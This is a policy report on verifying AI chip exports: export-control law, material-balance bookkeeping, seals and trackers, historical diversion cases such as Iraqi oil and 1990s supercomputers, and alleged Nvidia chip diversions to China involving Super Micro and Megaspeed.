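# Tamper-Resistant Metering and Tracking for Verifying Cross-Border Transfers of AI Chips

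## What must be verified when AI chips cross a border

AI chips, also called accelerators or data-centre GPUs, are processors built for training and running AI models. Data centres buy them by the thousand, usually already mounted in servers or racks. The United States restricts where the most powerful ones may go and who may have them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these export controls and grants or refuses licences. Some AI chips are diverted, meaning they are moved to a place or user that their export authorisation does not allow. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of enforcement by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes one network that allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong.

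*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) defines verification as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has violated the controls. The companies that buy, ship and hold the chips initially have most of that information.

### From designer to data centre

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, contracts out their fabrication, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan, and other firms package and test them. A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE then mounts the chips in servers. Some customers buy directly from the designer, some from the server builder, and others through distributors and resellers. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These distributors rarely sell to the final customer and instead sell to resellers, which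 are numerous, mostly small and spread around the world.

The longest route has the most changes of custody, meaning physical possession, which may pass on a different day from ownership.

| Change of custody | Typical record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Designer to server builder | Purchase order, invoice, serial numbers | The two companies |
| Server builder to distributor | Commercial invoice, shipping manifest | The two companies |
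| Any seller to a carrier | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | The carrier and the shipper |
| Distributor to reseller | Sales contract, warehouse receiving report | The two companies |
| Reseller to data centre | Delivery papers, intake record, inventory log | The reseller and the data-centre operator |

Nearly every record in the table belongs to a party to the sale. The carrier is the exception, but it handles closed boxes, and its bill of lading describes the contents as the shipper declared them.

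The US government has its own records of some shipments, because a company exporting from the United States must file the details electronically beforehand. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all consult these filings. A server assembled in Taiwan and shipped directly to Malaysia never passes through the United States, so it generates no such filing.

The official record is even less complete after delivery. Licence applications and export filings show BIS the total shipped to a customer over time, but not what is in the customer's building today. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. They cite one scheme for approved data centres that did, with reports to BIS twice a year. BIS has since abolished it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

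*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, said that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. It proposed a central registry of each controlled chip's identifier, owner and authorised location. Three years later Grunewald, who co-wrote the paper, was still proposing a registry, now with Avellar.

### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

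US law distinguishes exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and a single server can go through all three. BIS defines them in *Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations, which sets the regulations' scope. Shipping a server from California to a reseller in Singapore is an export. If the reseller ships it on to Malaysia, that is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian buyer then sells it to another firm in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country. Such a change can require a new licence even if the server doesn't move.

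The law treats a shipment as an export to its destination, not to the countries it passes through. If the server only passes through Singapore on its way to a known buyer in Malaysia, the shipment is an export to Malaysia.

BIS pursues in-country transfers as well. In January 2026 it reached a $1.5 million settlement with a European company whose subsidiary in China had passed chipmaking items to a factory on the Entity List, the BIS list of parties subject to special licence requirements, according to Morrison Foerster. The items were already in China, and the breach was transferring them to that factory.

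Whether a movement needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS assesses the item mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. As of January 2025, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), the main control covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their TPP per unit of chip area was high enough.

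According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed a licence for about 40 countries and for any company, wherever it operated, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A new rule, in force since 19 November, extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight list a further requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved parties.

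Recipients headquartered in the US do not need a licence in the five added countries, provided the reporting requirement is met. Law firms disagree about who must report. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must do so, while according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the recipient must report monthly. Under either reading, a party to the sale supplies the information.

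In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain earlier-generation chips to China, under conditions that include independent testing. Some chips are therefore in China lawfully, and an investigator who finds a chip there must still establish whether BIS licensed that particular chip.

### Why US rules follow the chip abroad

A US-origin item remains subject to US export regulations no matter how many times its owners re-export, transfer or sell it, according to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015). Otherwise, a company in a third country could buy a chip and send it to any destination without US restrictions.

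A chip fabricated in Taiwan is not of US origin in the ordinary sense, so BIS regulates it through the foreign direct product rule. The rule places a foreign-made chip under US jurisdiction if the chip is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a factory (or a major component of one) that is itself such a product. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies to shipments anywhere in the world.

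Legal authority over what happens to chips abroad does not provide the means to observe it. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does later only if they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Still, a seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, and may not "self-blind" by arranging not to receive information. The foreign reseller is also liable, and BIS can impose a civil penalty on it unilaterally, though an arrest requires an indictment and extradition.

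Inspecting that reseller's records is harder. Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. BIS has statutory authority to check shipments abroad after delivery, but under its rules, officials are to act consistently with the host country's law as far as possible.

### Four separate questions

If a licence authorises 1,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia, inspectors must verify whether the chips arrived, whether they are still there, who owns them, and who uses them. Each question needs its own evidence, because answering one does little to answer the others.

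An inspector can verify once that the chips have arrived, using shipping records and a count at the loading dock, provided that nobody has swapped the contents of the crates on the way. Their continued presence must be checked repeatedly, because chips that were installed in March can be removed in April. The two checks also require different technology, because a chip in a crate has no power and cannot respond to a signal, while an installed chip can prove its identity over a network. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would use this capability.

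Ownership depends on contracts and company registers. It can change without the chips moving, and a shell company can hide it from the start. Use is even harder to establish from outside, because the same chips can run a hospital's software and a weapons laboratory's on the same day. Avellar and Grunewald divide the field into location, user and use, with arrival and continued presence both under location. Verifying a transfer mostly means establishing whether the chips arrived and whether they are still there, and seals, trackers and location checks deal mainly with these two questions.

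A company in China can still rent computing power from the Malaysian data centre over the internet, without the chips moving. For years, BIS considered such a service outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The November 2026 rule changed this by requiring a licence when a supplier knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or the other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates that total with about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. This works out to roughly 16,000 TPP per chip, more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

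The rule can also cover chips installed years ago. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs authorisation if it starts using its existing hardware to provide the restricted access. Without authorisation, it could pass every location check and still be breaking the law, and an investigator would have to look at its customer accounts to find out.

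### The material balance

For a whole site, the questions of arrival and continued presence come down to bookkeeping. A material balance compares what should be at a site, according to records of receipts and shipments, with what an inspector counts there. Nuclear inspectors use the method for uranium and plutonium, and shops do much the same at stocktaking. For chips it takes two lines:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − retirements = expected stock

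expected stock − counted stock = unaccounted for

Retirements are chips that have failed or that the operator has scrapped. A data centre that begins the year with 2,000 chips, receives 1,000, ships 300 to another site and retires 10 has an expected stock of 2,000 + 1,000 − 300 − 10 = 2,690. If inspectors count 2,600, 90 chips are unaccounted for, about 3 per cent of the expected stock.

Those 90 chips may be in China, at a repair shop, or in a storeroom that the inspectors missed, or a clerk may have entered a shipment late. The inspectors cannot tell which from the arithmetic alone, but they can ask the operator to account for a specific number of chips. A negative result also needs explaining, since it means that the site holds chips it has no papers for.

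The balance is only as accurate as its entries, and the operator writes most of them. If the operator has sold 90 chips illegally and records 100 retirements instead of the actual 10, the expected stock falls to 2,600 and the discrepancy disappears. Recording 910 receipts instead of 1,000 has the same effect. Inspectors can detect underreported receipts by comparing them with the sender's shipment records, as long as the sender is honest. To detect false retirements, they need the retired chips or other proof that the chips were destroyed. The operator can also inflate the count itself if inspectors can't tell a rack of dummies from a rack of chips.

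Inspectors should also calculate the balance separately for each model, because otherwise an operator could replace new chips with old ones without changing the total. Analysts add up capacity across models by converting it into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

### Meters, seals and trackers

Entries can come from a device rather than from the operator. A meter measures a quantity and keeps a running record of it. In a data centre, it might record power drawn or computing work done. A seal closes an opening so that nobody can get in without breaking or removing the seal, like the numbered plastic tie through the pin of a fire extinguisher. A tracker reports its position over time.

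A tracker reports only its own position. If a smuggler takes it out of the crate and leaves it in the authorised warehouse, it will keep reporting that location. Shippers therefore need a seal, or something equivalent, to tie the tracker to the goods.

All of these devices are held by people who may want them to give false readings, and engineers describe their defences with three terms that are easy to confuse. A tamper-evident device shows traces of interference that an inspector can find, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. This protection is cheap, but it is useless if nobody inspects the device or if the holder can buy a replacement seal. A tamper-resistant device is difficult and costly to interfere with, but someone with enough time and the right tools can still defeat it, as with a bank safe. A tamper-responding device detects interference and reacts to it. For example,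 the card reader at a shop till erases its secret keys when someone opens the case. That reaction needs a power source, usually a battery, and a false alarm can disable an honest owner's equipment.

One device can combine all of these properties. How much of each it needs depends on how long an attacker can work on it undisturbed. A thief may have a few minutes alone with a shop's card reader, while a data-centre operator has the chips, and any device attached to them, in its own building for years.

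## How other controlled goods were diverted where monitoring was weak

Before AI chips, governments lost track of other goods whose movements they controlled or taxed. Iraq could not account for some of its oil after the 2003 invasion, Kenya lost tax on cargo that was supposed to pass through the country but stayed there, and American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Poor measurement contributed each time, as did corruption and weak enforcement, and the evidence doesn't always separate their effects.

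### Iraqi oil after 2003

Crude oil flows from a well through pipelines to a refinery or an export terminal. Working meters at each point let a government compare how much oil left the wells with how much arrived. Iraq had meters at many locations, but many were unusable because the operators could not get spare parts. Officials instead estimated pipeline flow or relied on reports from on-site staff.

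In *Rebuilding Iraq* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, compared two American estimates of Iraqi oil production from June 2003 to December 2006. The State Department based its estimate on daily reports from Iraq's oil ministry and state oil companies. The Energy Department's statisticians based theirs on trade publications, OPEC data and their own analysis, and their figure was generally 100,000 to 300,000 barrels a day lower. The gap was roughly 5 to 14 per cent of the State Department's 2006 average of 2.1 million barrels a day, and was worth $5 million to $15 million a day at $50 a barrel.

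The gap is the difference between two estimates, neither based on comprehensive metering, so it does not measure how much oil was stolen. GAO offered several explanations besides theft. Iraq had little storage, so operators at Kirkuk pumped crude back into the ground when they could not refine or export it, and daily figures could count the same oil twice. The Energy Department published monthly and had time to correct such errors. In May 2007, GAO called corruption, theft and sabotage possible factors. Two months later, in testimony to Congress, GAO (2007) said that inadequate metering, reinjection, corruption, theft and sabotage accounted for the discrepancy, which it now put at $1.8 billion to $5.5 billion a year. That range is the same daily number of barrels at the same price, multiplied by 365, so the larger figure is not evidence for the firmer wording.

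Overstated production was a serious alternative to theft as an explanation for the gap in Iraq's oil figures. Zawya's (2007) account of the draft report noted that Iraq and the State Department were both under pressure to show results. Suppose the oil companies report 2.1 million barrels a day, but officials can trace only 1.9 million to refineries and terminals. An auditor would need meters at the wells to explain the difference. A reading of 2.1 million would mean that 200,000 barrels a day are disappearing along the way, while a reading of 1.9 million would mean that the reports were wrong and nothing is missing.

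Auditors had asked for meters many times. The UN first raised the lack of them in 1996, when Iraq was under sanctions. After the invasion, the Security Council provided for an independent body, the International Advisory and Monitoring Board, to oversee the fund that received Iraq's oil income. The accounting firm KPMG audited the fund and found that, without meters, nobody could say how much oil smugglers had taken out of the country in 2003, according to Dawn (2004). KPMG also qualified its opinion on the fund's accounts, meaning that it would not vouch for them without reservation, partly because there were no meters, as UN News' *Audit finds all UN Oil-for-Food money was properly transferred* reported. The board's chairman, Jean-Pierre Halbwachs, told reporters that unless oil was measured at the source, nobody could guarantee that all of it was accounted for. He expected the fix to take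 more than a year, according to UN News' *Board overseeing Iraq oil revenues briefs Security Council*.

The occupation authority in Iraq approved a budget for oil meters in June 2004, but security and technical problems stopped the contract. CNN's *'Massive problems' tracking Iraq oil* (2005) reported that Iraq still had no system for metering its output in December 2005. In June 2006 the board reported that the government had engaged Shell as a consultant, with two years to set up a measuring system. By May 2007, eleven years after the UN's first complaint, the United States was still rebuilding the meters at Al-Basrah, the main export terminal.

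KPMG produced something close to a material balance for fuel oil, a heavy refinery product. Over six months of 2004, recorded production exceeded recorded domestic use and exports by 618,203 tons, worth about $69 million, according to CorpWatch's *Iraq Can't Explain $69 Million in Fuel Oil From '04, Audit Says*. The auditors received no satisfactory explanation. Because they worked from the oil ministry's records, they could show that the entries disagreed, but not where the fuel had gone or whether all of it had existed.

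### Transit cargo in East Africa

Kenya does not charge import taxes on cargo that lands there on its way to Uganda, Rwanda or Burundi. Kenyans call it dumping when a trader declares goods for Uganda but sells them in Kenya. The trader keeps the unpaid tax as profit and can undercut importers who paid it.

Kenya's older defence against dumping was to make importers deposit cash, buy an insurance bond or obtain a bank guarantee to cover the taxes in case the goods went astray. TradeMark Africa's *Has EA customs model made dumping easy* says this made dumping expensive. Traders complained that the bonds tied up their working capital and that the revenue agencies slowed their trucks. Kenya then gave up its bonds to make way for a common customs territory with its neighbours, which the commentary describes as a system built on trust. It may not have given them up entirely, because the customs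 territory introduced a single bond covering the journey from the port to the destination. Less than two years later, Kenya was persuading its neighbours to launch a common system for tracking cargo.

Tracking did not end the problem. In 2019, a group that included tracking companies, clearing agents and transporters allegedly cost the Kenya Revenue Authority $19.1 million by switching off trackers before trucks reached the border and unloading the goods for sale in Kenya. The authority had approved eight companies to monitor transit goods. The account comes from Legalbrief's *How Kenyan cartel dumped cargo* (2020), which summarised documents seen by the newspaper *The Nation*. The dollar figure is uncertain because it comes from a press account of an allegation, but the method is plausible and needs no technical skill if the people who monitor the trackers take part.

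### American supercomputers in the 1990s

The closest precedent for AI chips is the high-performance computer. In the 1990s the US government rated these machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of the TPP measure that BIS now applies to chips. From January 1996, exporters could sell machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS without a licence to civilian customers in about 50 countries of concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel. They still needed a licence to sell to military customers there. Exporters had to decide whether a customer was civilian or military, and some officials and companies doubted that they could tell, particularly in China.

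The number of licences for such computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

Congress reacted with a law that took effect on 18 November 1997. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern, which gave the government ten days to demand a licence application. Commerce also had to visit every such machine after delivery, whether or not the sale had needed a licence. It sent pairs of agents on trips of two or three weeks, or used commercial officers from the local embassy. They were to record the serial number, check for upgrades, ask who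 had remote access, and look for signs of military ownership.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives the results for the first year:

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Other countries | 35 | 9 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

Outside China, Commerce checked about half the computers. China refused visits on sovereignty grounds until June 1998, when it signed a non-binding arrangement with the United States. The arrangement did not cover the 105 computers already delivered. Exporters then shipped another 82 without the Chinese end-user certificate needed for a visit, because Commerce did not require one until February 1999.

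Commerce rated all 104 completed visits favourable, meaning that somebody had seen the computer and that nothing contradicted the terms of the export. One check that was still open found that a distributor had apparently resold two computers to a military user.

A favourable visit established where the machine was that day, but not what it was used for. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that an owner can easily conceal how a computer is being used, and that the visiting officers had no computer-specific training. Experts could have examined the machine's internal data, but this would have been costly and intrusive. Commerce said that it no longer reviewed computer logs, made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and that the exporter was ultimately responsible for monitoring such safeguards.

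Checks after export did not always establish even where the goods were. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) reviewed 428 visits made in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 to check dual-use goods of all kinds. Over the same period, Commerce had approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern. Agents made 104 of the visits at the importer's office rather than the user's, and they rated 62 visits favourable without seeing the item. In Russia, they went to inspect thermal cameras that a company had bought for demonstrations. All but one were out in the field, and the agents took the company's word for those. Commerce replied that the auditors had overstated the role of these visits, although its own guidance described them as the first line of defence against illegal transfers after export.

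### Common faults in the monitoring

Four faults recur in these cases, though the Kenyan evidence is too thin to test for all of them.

1. Officials measured the goods at one end only. Even perfect meters at Iraq's export terminals would have covered just the exports, about 1.5 million of the 2.1 million barrels a day reported in 2006, and would have left the wells unmeasured. Commerce had details of the computers that left the United States, but in the first year it confirmed the arrival of about one in four.

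2. The people who supplied the figures had an interest in them. Iraq's oil companies reported their own output, and approved tracking companies allegedly helped to hide the cargo that they were paid to follow. Almost 96 per cent of US high-performance computer exports over two years needed no licence, and for these the government relied on the sellers' reports. Some sellers listed a reseller as the final user, and one gave the purpose of several machines as "resale". Another company required its resellers by contract to name the final customer, so better records were possible.

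3. Nobody reconciled the records. Two US departments held different figures for Iraqi production for more than three years, and neither had the measurements to settle which was right. When the serial number on a machine abroad did not match the manufacturer's, Commerce could record the visit as "inconclusive", although a mismatch may mean that somebody has swapped the machine.

4. A gap had no consequence. Iraq's monitoring board could ask for meters but had no authority to require action, according to the United Nations' *Press conference by advisory board for Iraq Development Fund*. Commerce put 53 companies on a watch list after 81 unfavourable visits worldwide, but the list was secret and the companies could still obtain licences. Its officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a visit, although they also admitted that their database did not record how cases began.

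### Was poor measurement the cause?

Someone who steals oil needs a buyer and usually an accomplice, so a broken meter alone is not enough to make theft possible. In each case, corruption or weak enforcement may have caused the loss, and the missing measurements may only have concealed its size.

Subsidies are a strong rival explanation for the diversion of Iraq's refined fuels, such as petrol and diesel. State Department officials estimated that 10 to 30 per cent of these fuels went to the black market or out of the country. Subsidies kept Iraqi prices far below those in neighbouring countries, which made smuggling profitable, and some government officials may have shared in the profits. Under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund, the government raised fuel prices five times to reduce the incentive. A later audit credited both the lower subsidy and new meters at the export terminals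 with reducing smuggling, according to Iraq Oil Report's *Int'l audit of Iraq's oil revenues show more to be done*. The two changes came too close together to tell how much each contributed.

Iraq's electricity grid also shows that devices and guards offer little protection against the people around them. Customers deliberately damaged some of their meters. The electricity ministry paid tribal chiefs $60 to $100 per kilometre to protect power lines, but some of the tribes sold material from fallen lines.

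Missing measurement explains well why auditors did not know how much crude oil was lost, but it is a poor explanation for the loss itself, whose size is uncertain. Missing measurement and corruption can also reinforce each other, because an official who profits from smuggling has good reason to leave a meter broken. There is no evidence that anyone in Iraq left meters broken for this reason, and insecurity and a shortage of parts are enough to explain most of the delay in getting them working.

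Corruption better explains the Kenyan case, because the devices existed and, if the allegation is true, the people in charge of them turned them off. In neighbouring Tanzania, U4's *Corruption and integrity in Tanzania's tax administration* traces the risk of corruption in tax collection to organised crime, weak law enforcement and political interference, among other causes, and more trackers would not remove any of these. Still, a tracking system's design affects how many people a smuggler must bribe. One accomplice is enough if an alarm goes only to a private tracking company, but the smuggler needs several if it also goes to customs officers in two countries. With a bond, the trader loses money if the goods don't reach their destination, unless customs releases the bond because of forged papers.

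With the supercomputers, most of the fault lay in enforcement. Better tracking after delivery would not have stopped the sales to the Russian laboratory, because the rules had left exporters to screen their own customers. The ten-day notice addressed this directly. In its first year or so, the government reviewed 938 proposed sales and demanded licence applications for 101. Nine of those involved customers that had already received American machines without a licence. In China, the government refused entry, so an instrument on the computer would have helped only if it could report remotely. The two machines that the distributor resold are the best argument for checking, since a visit exposed a diversion that did not appear in the sales records.

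Commerce also argued that visiting every computer would soon become impossible as machines grew faster and cheaper and more of them passed the threshold, but it gave GAO no analysis of when that would happen. An earlier Stanford University study for the government had suggested that tracking becomes difficult at between 200 and several thousand units, a range too wide to confirm or refute Commerce's claim. One data centre can now hold more controlled chips than that, but a single visit can cover thousands of them because they are in the same building, whereas Commerce's agents had to find 390 computers across 19 countries.

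## How AI chips have been diverted, and how many

Public evidence that AI chips have been diverted to China varies widely in strength, and guilty pleas are the strongest. An indictment contains only what prosecutors think they can prove, and a gap between import records and a count of machines could have causes other than diversion. Estimates of the whole trade are weaker still because they depend on guesses about undetected diversion. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for most of the known volume, and only the Super Micro case has led to criminal charges.

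### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server builder Super Micro: a co-founder who sat on its board, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they directed a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege it had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China without a licence.

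The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 bought, whether or not they reached China. Prosecutors estimated the value of diverted servers only for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research organisation that tracks computing capacity, quotes an allegation that most of the servers went there and that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many. If that is right, the diverted servers were worth more than $1.25 billion.

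The defendants also allegedly staged thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouse space to falsify the count in an August 2025 audit by Super Micro's compliance staff. Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared during a Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December. Comparing the buyer's records with the seller's might not have exposed the missing servers, because people on both sides allegedly prepared false documents.

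The contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and the Taiwan manager was a fugitive when the indictment became public. Super Micro is not a defendant. The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the case against the other two men or establish how many servers reached China.

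Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations in server purchases. Its home affairs ministry complained that Super Micro had offered only limited cooperation, while the company said it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

### The gap in Megaspeed's inventory

Megaspeed, founded in Singapore in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, is one of its customers. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November of that year, containing about 136,000 chips. That count comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia's staff catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to a passage from Bloomberg that Epoch AI quotes.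 With no opening stock and no known shipments or retirements, the material balance is:

0 + 136,000 − 0 − 0 = 136,000 expected

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 unaccounted for

The gap is 37 per cent of the expected stock. Some of the missing chips may have been in storage, at sites that Nvidia did not visit, or with another lawful owner in the region. Late delivery can explain only part of the gap. More than half of the imports were from Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after Hopper (the H100 and H200). According to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's report, one batch of Blackwells had arrived the month before, but most had been there for more than six months.

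The figures are inconsistent when the balance is calculated separately for each chip generation. Megaspeed must have imported at least 68,000 Blackwells, but Nvidia's visitors reportedly saw only a few thousand. If they saw 5,000, at least 63,000 Blackwells were missing, which is more than the overall gap of 50,000. The other 81,000 chips in the count would then be older models, but the customs data show that Megaspeed imported at most 68,000 of those. This surplus of at least 13,000 suggests that the two records cover different purchases or dates. Megaspeed may have bought some chips that were already in Malaysia. The 50,000 gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but a poor measure of how many chips went missing.

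Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 23 December 2025 it said there was no evidence of illegal transfers, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia, which had already put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, said the same month that its own review had found no evidence of diversion.

The US investigation began in 2024. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) said that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that the "no sell" listing followed in June. BIS agents and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed in person that month, but the departments did not say what they found. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, though the statement announced no charges, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*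 noted. Singapore's police are also investigating.

In November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the six is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which calls the listing erroneous and says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

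The "no sell" listing may not have stopped deliveries. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, directly or through third parties. Nvidia says it had Commerce's permission to ship, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that Reuters later reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, but that these do not show hardware reaching China. Much of that business was renting computing power in data centres abroad to Chinese customers, which US rules largely allowed at the time.

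### A serial number in Shanghai

A chip found in China is better evidence of diversion than a chip missing from an inventory. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of a Blackwell rack in the loan filings of a company at a Shanghai data centre, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported. The rack holds 72 chips, and shipping one to China has always required a US licence. A public warranty database listed Gigabyte of Taiwan as the manufacturer. Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer. According to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*, it later matched the serial numbers to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 but could not establish how the equipment had got to China.

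The data centre has business links to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware there. The filings cover only equipment that companies pledged as security for loans, so they cannot show how much else is in the building.

### Smaller cases and other routes

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, mapped three routes to China from public records:

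- Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The chips came inside larger contracts, through companies without recognised credentials.
- Between 2023 and 2025, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
- Opaque ownership may conceal Chinese interests in an importer. C4ADS's example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia maintains that the company has no Chinese shareholders.

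The first two routes together account for about $15 million, or 0.6 per cent of what Company-1 spent. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents named. It would have missed any shipment declared as something else. The finding on the third route concerns ownership and adds no chips to the count.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California company, Earthmade Computer, for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The sales allegedly took place in 2023 and 2024, with Malaysia and Singapore as the declared destinations. One order was for 27 H100 servers, at about $7.6 million in total. Shipping papers gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice later told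 a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips at eight per server. The true number may differ, because some of the servers held the older A100.

US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over an alleged plan to send chips worth millions of dollars to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026). Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. By mid-November, the Department of Justice counted 17 defendants in six investigations since the start of the current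 administration.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware physically in China, not computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It combines a model that counts chips leaving lawful supply chains with one that counts chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the models should roughly agree.

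The diversion model starts with allegations from 2024 and 2025. Epoch's figures imply that a B200, a Blackwell chip, is worth about 2.5 H100s, which is why the total in H100 equivalents is more than 1.5 times the number of chips.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

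The smallest case involves a student with six chips. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 89 per cent of the total, and without Megaspeed the total would fall to 171,000.

Epoch next discounts the allegations by assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips did. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80 per cent. Finally, it divides the result by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that has come to light.

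A simplified version of the calculation uses a single value for each input. Three-quarters of the Super Micro servers, the midpoint between half and all, is 106,000 H100-equivalents. Half of Megaspeed's gap adds 55,000 and the smaller cases add 30,000, which brings the sum to 191,000. Eighty per cent of that is about 153,000. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the diverted chips, the total is about 612,000. Epoch instead runs a simulation that repeatedly draws random values for each input, and gets a median of 530,000 with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

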